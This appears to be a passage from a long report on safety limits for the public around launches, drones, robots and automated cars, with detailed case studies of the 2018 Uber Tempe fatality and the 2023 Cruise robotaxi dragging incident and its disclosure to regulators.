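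The duty continues below 1 in 1,000,000, although HSE would not usually press for further reductions there. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* argues that the nuclear industry and its regulators have badly misapplied this threshold. The nuclear regulator divided the one-in-a-million risk by the standard estimate of how deadly radiation is, and got a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for people living near a plant. That is a quarter of the dose from one transatlantic flight, and the average person in Britain receives 2.7 millisieverts a year, nearly all of it from natural and medical sources. The target is meant to mark where inspectors stop asking for further reductions, but the review found that companies and regulators treat it as a goal, which raises costs for no meaningful gain in safety.

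In response to the review, the government told the UK Parliament that it would convene an independent panel on how the nuclear industry and its regulators interpret the framework. Separately, HSE is reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors. The review's criticism mainly concerns the lowest risks, where further precautions bring almost no benefit. It is a much weaker argument for raising the public's upper limit of 1 in 10,000.

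### Rocket launches

American rules for commercial spaceflight put both individual and collective limits into binding law. As the FAA (2026), the US aviation regulator, announced in March, it now licenses all launches under one set of rules, Part 450. Its limits are in the eCFR's *Safety Requirements*, part of a continuously updated online copy of US federal regulations. They count casualties, meaning deaths and serious injuries, and they apply to each launch:

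| Limit per launch | Public | Neighbouring operations personnel |
|---|---|---|
| Collective risk (expected casualties) | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| Individual risk (chance of becoming a casualty) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The FAA's original proposal, *Streamlined Launch and Reentry Licensing Requirements* (Federal Register, 2019), defined neighbouring operations personnel as members of the public inside a launch site or an adjacent one who have safety, security or other critical tasks to do there and have been told about the launch. A security guard at another company's launch pad is one example. These people had no say in the launch, so they are more like a postal worker who meets another company's robot on her round than like a crew. Still, the law lets a launch company expose each of them to ten times the risk it may impose on someone outside the site.

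A launch can pass the collective test and fail the individual one. Suppose ten people live on a ranch close to the flight path, and there is a town of 100,000 further away:

| | People | Risk to each | Expected casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranch | 10 | 5 in 1,000,000 | 0.00005 |
| Town | 100,000 | 2 in 10,000,000,000 | 0.00002 |
| Total | 100,010 | | 0.00007 |

The total is below 0.0001, so the launch passes the collective test. But each person on the ranch faces five times the individual limit, so the company may not launch until it changes the flight path or persuades the ranchers to leave for the day. If the ten were neighbouring operations personnel, the same launch would be legal, because their individual risk would be half the individual limit for that group and their collective risk a quarter of the collective limit.

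The collective limit is needed too. If a rocket flew over ten million people and put each at a risk of 1 in 10 billion, each person's risk would be far below the individual limit, but the expected casualties would be 0.001, ten times the collective limit. HSE's annual limits have no such general check on total risk, apart from the guideline on disasters and the duty to reduce risk where practicable.

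The American rules also have a gap: they limit the risk from each launch but not the total over a year. Someone living near a busy site who was exposed to the maximum allowed individual risk in each of 100 launches in a year would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a casualty that year. This mattered little when launches were rare. The FAA's *LIFTOFF* reports that the agency authorized a record 204 commercial space operations in fiscal 2025, though across many sites. If a delivery robot passed the same front door twenty times a day, a limit per trip would protect the people living there even less without a yearly cap.

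### The people on board

There is no such limit for the passengers. Instead, the eCFR's *Human Space Flight Requirements* (2006) set out what the company must tell them. Before it takes any money, it must list in writing every known hazard that could kill or seriously injure them, say that there are also unknown ones, and explain that the US government has not certified the vehicle as safe for carrying people. It must also tell them how many people have flown in space, how many of those died or were seriously injured, and how its own vehicle has performed. Passengers must have the chance to ask questions aloud. Each then signs and dates a form that names the vehicle and states that she understands the risk and is there voluntarily. The company must also train her for smoke, fire, loss of cabin pressure and emergency exit.

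This comes close to informed consent, but the law firm Procido LLP argues in *FAA's informed consent rules leave space tourists flying blind* that it falls short. The FAA requires companies to explain the risks only in general terms, and Procido is particularly concerned about health problems that appear months or years later. If paying volunteers who can question the company may not be properly informed, pedestrians are unlikely to be better informed by a notice on a lamp-post.

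Crew members have duties to the public as well. They must train for their roles so that the vehicle will not harm people on the ground, and pilots must practise steering it away from the public in case the crew has to abandon it in flight.

### Drones and people who are not involved

The European drone regulation, (EU) 2019/947, calls a bystander an "uninvolved person," meaning anyone who is not participating in the flight or who is not aware of the operator's instructions and safety precautions. To count as involved, a person must both participate and know the instructions and precautions. A friend who agrees to stand in the field but doesn't know what to do if the drone loses control is still uninvolved, as is a passer-by who happens to know the safety procedure.

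Under guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency, a person counts as involved in a drone flight only if she explicitly consents, even if only to being flown over, and receives clear instructions for what to do if the drone behaves unexpectedly. She must also broadly understand the risk and be free to refuse without having to miss the event. At a music festival, a loudspeaker announcement or a line on the ticket is not enough, so the operator has to ask each person. By that standard, hardly anyone on a pavement counts as involved with the delivery robots that use it.

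The category determines how close a drone may come. In the EU's lowest-risk class of flights, the lightest drones may pass over uninvolved people but not crowds. Heavier ones, up to 4 kilograms, must normally stay at least 30 metres away from uninvolved people horizontally, or 5 metres in a low-speed mode. The heaviest may fly only where the pilot reasonably expects not to endanger any uninvolved person. EU law therefore protects people mainly by keeping drones away from them, which is hard to do with machines on a pavement two metres wide.

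The United States limits how badly a drone may hurt the person it hits. For routine flights over people, drones in one FAA category must not cause an injury as severe as a rigid object would by transferring 11 foot-pounds of energy (about 15 joules). A 1-kilogram object moving at just under 20 kilometres an hour has that much energy. A drone that crumples on impact can carry more energy and still meet the limit. Another category raises the limit to 25 foot-pounds, but its drones may not fly over open-air crowds. They may fly over a closed site if everyone there has been warned, and elsewhere they may pass over people but not linger above them.

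On the closed site, an operator who gives a warning may therefore expose people to more than twice the impact energy otherwise allowed, without their consent. European law would still treat those people as uninvolved. Both American thresholds apply to "a human being" regardless of age or health, so the same limit covers an impact to an adult's shoulder and an impact to a baby's skull.

### Robots that touch people

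The main international safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, last revised in 2025. For robots that work beside people without a fence, it now limits the force and pressure allowed on each part of the body. ISO first published these limits in 2016 in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066. In that document, a robot that traps a worker's chest may press with at most 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kilograms. For most parts of the body, a brief knock may have up to twice the force allowed for trapping.

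The pressure limits come from an experiment at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the pressure at which pain began. The limits therefore mark roughly where pain starts in a healthy adult, which should leave some margin before injury. The experiment included no children or older people with brittle bones, so the margin for them is unknown.

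The 2016 limit for an adult is 220 newtons on the thigh and 65 on the face. A bumper designed to meet adults at thigh level could therefore hit a toddler in the face with more than three times the force allowed on an adult's face, before any adjustment for children.

ISO 10218 excludes service robots and consumer products that the public can access, so a company that cites the standard's contact limits for a pavement robot is using figures that were not meant for bystanders.

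Another standard, ISO 13482, covers robots that the public is more likely to encounter. Its 2014 edition applies to personal care robots, such as machines that fetch things around the house, help people walk or carry them, and ISO has been revising it to cover service robots more broadly. The standard relies more on the manufacturer's own risk assessment, which makes sense for such varied machines but leaves pedestrians without a numerical limit they could hold anyone to.

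Cutting the power stops a wheeled robot, but a humanoid robot that balances on two legs falls over and may land on the person who pressed the stop button. Older standards mostly did not need to address this hazard. In 2025 ISO began work on ISO 25785-1, a standard for robots that need active control to stay upright. It is for industrial machines, so other rules would still be needed for a humanoid in a shopping centre.

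### Whether the public should have a stricter limit

The numerical limits are all stricter for the public, but by different ratios. HSE's upper limit is ten times stricter for the public than for workers, and the limit on radiation doses is twenty times stricter. For launches, the limit on individual risk is ten times stricter for everyone else than for neighbouring personnel, but the limit on collective risk is only twice as strict. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* describes its factor of ten as a judgement and does not derive it. There is therefore a much stronger case for giving the public a stricter limit than for using any particular ratio.

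Part of that case is that workers are paid, trained and able to leave, at least in principle. Another part is that people in dangerous jobs are mostly adults who are well enough to work, while the public includes newborns, hospital patients and everyone else whom the Mainz experiment left out. Workers also go home after their shift, but people who live beside a hazard may be exposed to it day and night.

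The obvious objection to a stricter limit for the public is that a death is equally bad whoever dies. Such a limit can even increase the number of deaths if it pushes risk onto workers. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* gives the example of a chemical site that replaces its bulk tank with drums, which makes the neighbours safer but endangers the workers who change the drums. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tank exposes each of 50 neighbours to a 1 in 5,000 risk of death a year, or 0.01 expected deaths a year in total. Drums would cut each neighbour's risk to 1 in 50,000, or 0.001 expected deaths in total, but would add a risk of 1 in 2,000 for each of 20 workers, or 0.01 expected deaths. The switch would take the neighbours from above the public limit to well below it, but total expected deaths would rise from 0.01 to 0.011 a year, or one extra death every thousand years.

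HSE requires the company to count the risk that moving to drums would add for workers, so the company would first have to look for a better option, such as a smaller tank. If there were none, someone who only counted deaths would keep the tank, while someone who applied the limit would switch to drums or close the site.

The upper limit caps how much danger any one person has to bear for other people's benefit. A neighbour who gets no wage from the plant can reasonably ask for a lower cap than a worker, and this need not mean that the neighbour's life is worth more. The line for a broadly acceptable risk is the same for both groups, and a worker's death counts in the ALARP decision just as a neighbour's does. One extra death in a thousand years seems a fair trade for the neighbour's lower cap, but ten extra deaths a year would not be.

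Many workers cannot afford to leave their jobs, which weakens the argument that they accept the risks. This is a reason to make work safer, not to expose the public to more risk.

The hardest cases are activities that save lives. HSE points out that electricity kills people every year but saves many more, through heating, lighting and life-support machines. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* criticises the rule that regulators cannot count the illness a nuclear plant prevents by replacing gas when deciding on its safety measures, and calls for the government to consider such benefits when it sets the limits. A driverless car company could raise the same objection. If the system in the test district saved 40 lives a year and there was no fairer way to run it, HSE's limit would still rule it out, unless somebody decided that the 40 lives were an exceptional reason to keep it.

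## Uber in Tempe, 2018: testing an automated car on a public road

Arizona had no risk limit of this kind for automated cars on 18 March 2018, when one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at about ten at night. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own automated driving system. Uber intended the system to do all the driving on routes it had mapped, but the software was unfinished, so a safety driver sat at the wheel. The main account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame.

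### The last six seconds

The car was doing 44 mph (71 km/h) under a 45 mph limit when its radar first picked up Herzberg, about 107 metres ahead. The software then classified her in one way after another:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
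| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Stationary or moving along the next lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; software holds back the brakes for one second |
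| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; software starts to slow the car gently |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Safety driver turns the wheel |

(The car lost a little speed before the emergency because it was due to turn right at the next junction.)

The sensors detected Herzberg when she was several times the car's stopping distance away, but the software predicted her path wrongly. Whenever it changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. If a classification lasted for a moment, the software assumed that she would move as such objects normally do, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane meant travelling along the lane. So while Herzberg was walking across the road, the software kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane.

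The car's software never classified Elaine Herzberg, the woman the car killed, as a pedestrian. Even if it had, that alone would not have led it to predict that she would cross the road, because Uber had not programmed it to expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from a person's earlier movements, and only if it had consistently classified that person as a pedestrian.

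By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could avoid her only by braking harder than the software's limit of about 0.7 g, which Uber's rules treated as an emergency. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so in an emergency the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the safety driver a chance to act. If braking within the limit could then prevent the crash, the car would brake as hard as the limit allowed. If not, it would only slow gradually and sound an alarm. It would not brake hard just to make an impact less severe. But the braking needed to avoid a crash increases as the gap closes, so the car could brake hard after the delay only if the danger had eased.

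Police found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road. At that rate, it would have needed about 21 metres to stop, and roughly 22 metres remained when the software detected the emergency. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit Herzberg, but at far less than the actual 39 mph.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber switched this off whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo simulated the crash with its braking system on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had a stake in the result, but Thatcham, a British research centre, ran a similar test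 with a real car and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

### One trained person

Uber relied on the safety driver to cover all of these gaps. She was supposed to notice if the software misjudged a pedestrian and to brake herself if it delayed braking, although the car gave no warning when the one-second delay began.

The operator had three weeks' training and had completed this route 73 times. On the night of the crash she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds on this same stretch of road. She looked down six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to act, and it named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

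The NTSB found that people are very poor at monitoring automation, and that they miss more of its failures when failures are rare. Watching television is worse than letting one's mind wander, and Uber forbade it, but the company had good reason to expect it because it had caught 18 of its operators breaking the phone policy in the eleven months to February 2018. Every car had a camera pointing at the driver, yet managers rarely looked at the footage, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of the operator in the crash. In autumn 2017, Uber had removed the second employee, who sat in the passenger seat and took notes, so that it could run more cars. Cruise, a rival affiliated with General Motors, put two people in each car, according to Fortune (2019).

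On Uber's closed course, trainees practised with motorised dummies that stood in for jaywalking pedestrians, and drivers told investigators that they routinely met real jaywalkers. Yet Uber did not prepare its software for them, and nobody had prepared Herzberg to encounter an automated car. She could have seen its headlights, but the NTSB could not determine whether she misjudged its speed or assumed that it would brake for her, which would have been a reasonable guess about an ordinary driver.

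She was also crossing illegally, near signs directing pedestrians to the crosswalk, and had enough methamphetamine in her blood to impair her judgement. A brick path across the central reservation looked like a walkway, and the city later replaced it with rocks. Her mistakes help to explain the crash, but people cross roads in the wrong place every day, and a company that tests cars in a city has to plan for that.

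### Uber's management and Arizona's oversight

The NTSB traced Uber's choices to an "inadequate safety culture". The division that developed the cars employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who lacked experience in safety management, managed safety as an extra duty.

Uber suspended all testing on public roads for nine months. It resumed on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph, with two people in each car and a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. It had also removed the one-second delay and changed the frequency of its own radars so that the Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Since Uber made these changes in nine months, it would be hard to argue that safer testing had been impractical before the crash.

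Under an order that Arizona's governor issued on 1 March 2018, a company testing with nobody in the car had to send the state a written statement that it met a few basic requirements. Uber had a person in the car, so it only had to obey the ordinary law. The state thus treated a safety driver as enough protection for the public, without asking how the company trained or monitored the driver. The NTSB listed this insufficient oversight as a factor in the crash.

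The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal vehicle safety standards, invited companies to submit a safety self-assessment but did not require one or evaluate those it received. By late 2019 it had received 16, while California alone had issued 62 permits for testing with a driver. Uber broke no federal standard by switching off the Volvo's emergency braking, because no standard required cars to have it.

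Within two weeks of the crash, Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter for an undisclosed sum, so no court decided in their case whether Uber had been negligent. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, who had taken the case because the local prosecutor had a conflict of interest, found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The criminal courts punished only the safety driver, whose attention Uber had relied on. She was charged with negligent homicide. *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public* (Millar and Heppner, 2023) recounts that she eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

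### Whether the pedestrians were research subjects

Millar and Heppner compare public testing with medical trials. Even in the worst of the Covid-19 pandemic, they point out, we would have thought it grossly irresponsible to release vaccines first and test their safety afterwards. They argue that people exposed to tests of risky robots and AI systems deserve some of the same protections as patients in trials. They do not ask for randomised trials or onerous testing before release. They propose three principles:

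- Informed consent: tell people that they are part of an experiment, explain its purpose and risks, and give them a real chance to opt out.
- Standard of care: do not withhold a proven safeguard in order to test a new one.
- Adverse event reporting: disclose harms, so that others can judge the risk and tests can stop when the harm passes an agreed threshold.

Pedestrians were part of what Uber was studying, and they bore some of the risk. Uber needed real streets because people there do things that a closed course cannot fully reproduce, and it regularly reviewed the video that its cars recorded. Still, Herzberg was not quite like a patient in a drug trial, who takes the drug. She was only near the car being tested, more like someone who lives next door to a laboratory. US rules on human subjects would not have covered Uber's test in any case, since they mainly bind research with federal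 funding.

The standard-of-care principle fits this case best. Uber turned off the Volvo's automatic braking before it had an equal replacement, and that was wrong whether or not anyone could have asked Herzberg for consent. Medical researchers must normally compare a new treatment with the best proven one, and someone in front of a Volvo can fairly expect its automatic braking to work. It would therefore have been a poor defense for Uber to say that its Volvo was no worse than the many cars in 2018 that had no automatic braking.

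Reporting would probably have helped less. Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, but in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. A threshold based on injuries to pedestrians might therefore never have stopped the test. The 18 phone violations were a better warning. What companies have to count also matters. California makes them report how often the software or the driver ends automated driving, and the NTSB mentions critics who fear that this tempts companies to let the software keep driving in riskier situations.

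Consent is the hardest principle to apply. Millar and Heppner illustrate the principle with an experiment in which Facebook changed the emotional content of 689,003 users' news feeds. Facebook could have asked those users for consent, but Uber had no comparable way to ask Herzberg.

### Consent on a street, and the cost of delay

About 16,800 vehicles a day used Herzberg's side of the road. If everyone who passed had a veto, nobody could test a car there. In *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Menon and Alexander add that nobody has explicitly consented to the risk from human drivers either.

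Medical researchers sometimes cannot get consent either. For example, a doctor testing a treatment for cardiac arrest cannot ask an unconscious patient. US rules allow some such studies, but only if the treatment might benefit the patients themselves and the researchers have first consulted the community and announced the study publicly. Researchers therefore owe people other protections when individual consent is impossible, but Arizona required nothing comparable of Uber.

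US research rules also let an ethics board waive consent when a study poses no more than "minimal risk", defined partly by comparison with the risks of daily life. A car company could argue that its tests qualify because pedestrians face cars every day. This is a good argument if the test car, with its safety driver, is at least as safe as an ordinary car. Uber had not shown that it was, and had removed equipment that would have made it safer.

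The other reply is that delaying automated cars leads to more deaths. The NTSB told a Senate committee that crashes killed 36,560 people on US roads in 2018. Menon and Alexander cite an estimate by the think tank RAND that introducing automated cars as soon as they are slightly safer than human drivers, rather than much later, could prevent 500,000 deaths over fifty years. That is an average of 10,000 a year, far more than any testing programme has killed.

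But RAND's estimate is about cars that are already safer than human drivers. It supports testing an unfinished car with fewer safeguards only if the safeguards would seriously slow development. In Tempe, the safeguards would have required a second salary per car and some work on the radars. Uber lost nine months of testing on public roads because it left them out.

### Trash barrels in New York

University researchers usually need an ethics board's approval before they test robots on the public. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Bremers and colleagues, 2024) describes two wheeled rubbish bins that researchers drove around plazas in Manhattan and Brooklyn for a total of 20 hours. The bins looked autonomous, but two researchers sitting nearby steered them by remote control. The team had insurance against accidental damage and written permission from the business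 improvement district, the local body that manages the plaza. It asked people for consent only after they had interacted with a robot, and it did not ask passers-by. *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Fischer and Ju, 2025) explains that Cornell University's ethics board waived parts of informed consent because it judged the risk to be minimal.

The researchers got consent only after the encounter, when any physical risk had passed, so it covered only recordings and interviews. They put up no notices beforehand because notices might have changed how people behaved. The study therefore did little better than Uber at getting consent to physical risk.

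The important difference was that the researchers created less danger than Uber did. They first proposed robotic chairs, but moving chairs might have been a hazard, and the plaza's managers preferred bins. The bins moved only while an operator held down a button, and the motors shut off if no signal arrived for one second. Uber's car kept driving even when its safety driver did nothing.

Even so, the people around a robot may not agree that its risk is minimal. When Bu and colleagues moved the bins to a traffic island with a subway entrance in the middle, they received complaints that the robots put people at risk. People who disliked the robots also tended to leave or refuse an interview, so the interviews probably overstate how much the public liked them.

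### Recording who bears the risk

A company that cannot ask pedestrians for consent can at least write down what risk it is imposing on them and why it considers that risk acceptable. Engineers already write assurance cases, which are structured arguments that support each claim about a system with evidence. Menon and Alexander extend this method to ethics. The company first states its principles, including whether it will protect passengers ahead of pedestrians. It then sets out how it has traded some risks off against others, and who is exposed to each. It turns these choices into design requirements, checks that the car meets them, and watches for new behaviour once the car is on the road. Menon and Alexander also want companies to tell the public about these trade-offs.

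*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes a general test for such a case, under which using a system is acceptable if nobody affected could reasonably object. The test resembles Scanlon's contractualism.

An ethics assurance case for Uber's test might have claimed that the car put pedestrians at no more risk than an unmodified Volvo with an attentive driver. To support this, Uber would have needed to establish at least three things:

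| Supporting claim | Evidence in March 2018 |
|---|---|
| The software expects people to cross anywhere | Uber had not programmed it to |
| If the software misjudges someone, the car still brakes as well as an ordinary Volvo | The software delayed and limited braking, and the Volvo's own system was off |
| If the car does not brake, the safety driver will | Uber had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy, rarely reviewed footage and had removed the second employee |

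Any of these rows would have given a reviewer a reason to stop the test. But a company writes its own case, and perhaps nobody else will read it. Publishing the case would tell pedestrians more about the risk but wouldn't let them refuse it. Since the company accepts the risk on their behalf, somebody independent, such as a regulator, needs the power to reject it.

### Testing rules since the crash

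The NTSB recommended in 2019 that NHTSA make safety self-assessments compulsory and evaluate them. It also recommended that Arizona require companies to submit an application for expert review before any test. NHTSA has since focused more on reporting. In 2021 it ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or driver assistance, and it amended the order in June 2025. In January 2025 it proposed a voluntary national programme to review the safety of automated cars.

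States regulate automated-car testing differently. California requires a permit and trained test drivers even when someone is at the wheel. Pennsylvania's permits were voluntary in 2019, but a 2022 law made state authorisation compulsory. Arizona codified its approach in a 2021 statute that requires a written statement and a plan for dealing with the police only when a car has no human driver. Under that statute, a company that repeated Uber's test would not first have to show the state how it would keep its safety driver watching the road.

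## Cruise in San Francisco, 2023: duties after a pedestrian is hit

Since 2022, Cruise had been carrying paying passengers around San Francisco without safety drivers, who can stop and look under the car if they hit somebody. On 2 October 2023, another car threw a woman into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which drove over her, stopped, and then started moving again with her underneath. Carrier Management (2024) reported that she was injured but survived. The robotaxi probably could not have avoided hitting her, so the case mainly concerns what a company owes a stranger after the impact.

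### The collision

Cruise commissioned a technical review from the engineering firm Exponent. The company published the review, with many passages blacked out, alongside a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on what Cruise had told regulators (Cruise, 2024).

At about 9:29 pm the woman stepped into a crosswalk on 5th Street against the signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and paused in the next one, where a human driver in a Nissan hit her at about 21.7 mph (35 km/h) without braking. She tumbled over the bonnet and roof and fell into the robotaxi's lane. The Nissan's driver fled.

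The robotaxi hit her 0.78 seconds after she landed. Its software began braking only in the last quarter of a second, so the car had slowed from 19.1 mph to 18.6 mph when it reached her. The left front wheel ran over her, and the car halted less than two seconds after the impact. It stayed still for under a tenth of a second, then dragged her another 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 mph.

Exponent calculated that the software could have avoided her only by braking as soon as she landed, and concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. But an attentive human would have noticed the impact and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation".

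The software detected a collision but misjudged the woman's position. Cruise's cars were programmed to respond partly according to where the impact occurred. A frontal collision with a person should have triggered an emergency stop, while a side collision led the car to pull over. The woman was lying so low that the car's laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which stuck out towards the next lane, so the software treated the collision as a side impact. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, but it drove on because its map mislabelled the edge of that lane.

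A side camera had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but did not identify or track them. It finally stopped the car because the left rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which it treated as a malfunction.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), which the company had to file with the federal government, describes the same error more gently. It states that the car "braked aggressively" but still made contact, although the car had slowed by only half a mile an hour by then. It calls the dragging "pulling the individual forward".

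### Staying still and getting help

In most of the United States, a passer-by has no legal duty to help an injured stranger. But under the common law, someone whose conduct leaves a person helpless must generally take reasonable care to prevent further harm, even if they were not at fault. California also requires a driver involved in an injury crash to stop and give help. So the Nissan driver's fault for the first collision did not release Cruise from responsibility for what happened in the next few seconds.

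A human driver can meet this duty by leaving the car where it is and getting out to look. A company that removes the driver has to provide for it in advance through software and staff, because a person trapped under the car cannot reach the brake and may be unable to call anyone.

After any collision that might involve a person, a self-driving car should stay still until somebody has established where that person is. Pulling over is often sensible, because a car standing in a traffic lane may cause a second crash or block an ambulance. But moving off with a person underneath may kill them, which is far worse than delaying traffic after a harmless bump. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and wrote an update that it said would have kept the car in the San Francisco collision where it was.

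Remote staff could not have made up for the wrong default. A team in Arizona monitored accidents, and one of its members recalled that you could "see and hear the bumps". But the car made its final stop seven seconds after it started moving again, so the team had hardly any time to understand what was happening and intervene.

Someone also has to call for help. San Francisco's fire department said that 911 dispatchers received an alert at 9:31, about two minutes after the collision. Cruise's field staff arrived within 10 to 15 minutes of the collision. On an empty street at night, there may be no bystanders to make the call, so the company should call at once and leave the question of fault for later. Waymo says it called at once after one of its cars hit a child in Santa Monica in 2026.

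Firefighters who reach under a driverless car need to know that it will not move, and they have no driver to ask. In 2024 California passed AB 1777, which requires companies, starting in July 2026, to give emergency services a dedicated phone line and to fit each driverless car with a voice link to a remote human. The phone line and voice link help only if somebody answers quickly and can keep the car still.

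Driverless cars can also endanger patients by getting in the way of emergency crews. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, told companies to address a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (Claims Journal, 2026). *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (Popa, 2026) reported that cars had driven into emergency scenes and blocked ambulances, and that the agency wanted solutions by the end of the month. A week later, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (Claims Journal, 2026) described federal work on new safety requirements for how such vehicles behave on the road.

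### Who learned about the dragging

The woman had no way to find out why the car had moved, while Cruise had a 45-second video from nine cameras, the sensor data and the software. An injured person needs the company to preserve such records and hand them over, because her claim may depend on them. Even simple facts can be hard to settle. Accounts differ, for example, on whether a delivery robot in Tallinn drove away after an accident.

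Cruise kept the recordings and controlled who saw them. Police let the company take the car back to its premises instead of impounding it, and in exchange received a 14-second clip that did not show the dragging. The full video was ready at 2:14 am. An engineer told colleagues about the dragging at 3:45, but Cruise's system did not alert anyone until 6:28. More than 100 employees had received information about the dragging before the company met officials that day.

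| Audience | What Cruise showed or told them |
|---|---|
| NHTSA, at the meeting on 3 October | Part of the full video: the connection was poor, and an engineer paused at the impact and never resumed. Nobody mentioned the dragging. Cruise sent the full video about two and a half hours later |
| California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), 3 October | Disputed: most Cruise staff present recalled playing the full video, but the DMV and one employee did not. Nobody mentioned the dragging |
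| City police, fire and transport officials, 3 October | The full video, with a discussion of the dragging |
| Journalists | A clip that ended before the robotaxi hit the woman |
| NHTSA, in written reports | No mention of the dragging after one day or ten days; a mention in the report of 3 November |

Cruise also told reporters in a statement that the car had stopped immediately after hitting her. The staff who drafted the statement did not know this was false, but the company kept giving out the incomplete account into the afternoon, long after its leaders knew.

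The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. It found that executives had fixated on correcting news stories that blamed the robotaxi for the first impact. That correction was true and worth making, but it left out what the robotaxi did next. Cruise had also left a paralegal to handle its written reports with little supervision from its lawyers, although the federal rules required "post-crash details". Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

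The law firm's report did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive regulators. It concluded that staff had meant to let the video "speak for itself", and that they had told city officials, who might easily have passed the news on. The DMV did hear about the dragging from another agency. This is reasonable evidence against an organised cover-up, but the law firm was working for Cruise and General Motors and interviewed none of the regulators. A commentary by Stanford CIS (2024), a law and technology centre, objected to the report's talk of restoring trust, because being trusted is different from being trustworthy. It also noted that Exponent is known for working with defendants.

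Every driverless Cruise car ran software with the same defect, and the company did not pause its whole driverless fleet until 26 October. Other pedestrians were therefore exposed to the defect for more than three weeks after the crash. Regulators might have acted sooner if Cruise had explained it plainly on the first day.

### Penalties and the end of the service

On 16 October NHTSA began investigating whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. It had received two reports of crashes involving pedestrians and found two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The chief executive then resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 per cent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

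In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to settle with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, and $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA over its incomplete crash reports. That November, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. It paid a $500,000 criminal fine, and the prosecutors agreed to defer the charge for three years and drop it if the company kept to the terms. The admission is hard to reconcile with the law firm's more forgiving account, at least regarding the written report.

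The three penalties total about $2.1 million, which is small compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise. The press reported that the company settled with the injured woman for more than $8 million. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more than the fines, because it could not run its service in its home city without them. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing increasing competition and the cost of expansion. The collision may not have been the only cause, but by then Cruise had returned to the road only with safety drivers.

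### The federal crash-reporting order in 2026

The crash-reporting order now in force, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), runs until April 2028. It binds the manufacturers and operators on a list that NHTSA keeps, and private car owners do not have to report anything. It covers crashes on public roads in which the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. The deadline depends on the type of system and the harm:

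| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Driver assistance (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away, with none of the above | 5 days | No report |
| Only property damage, if it probably exceeds $1,000, or if the car was the only vehicle involved or struck something | 15th of the next month | No report |

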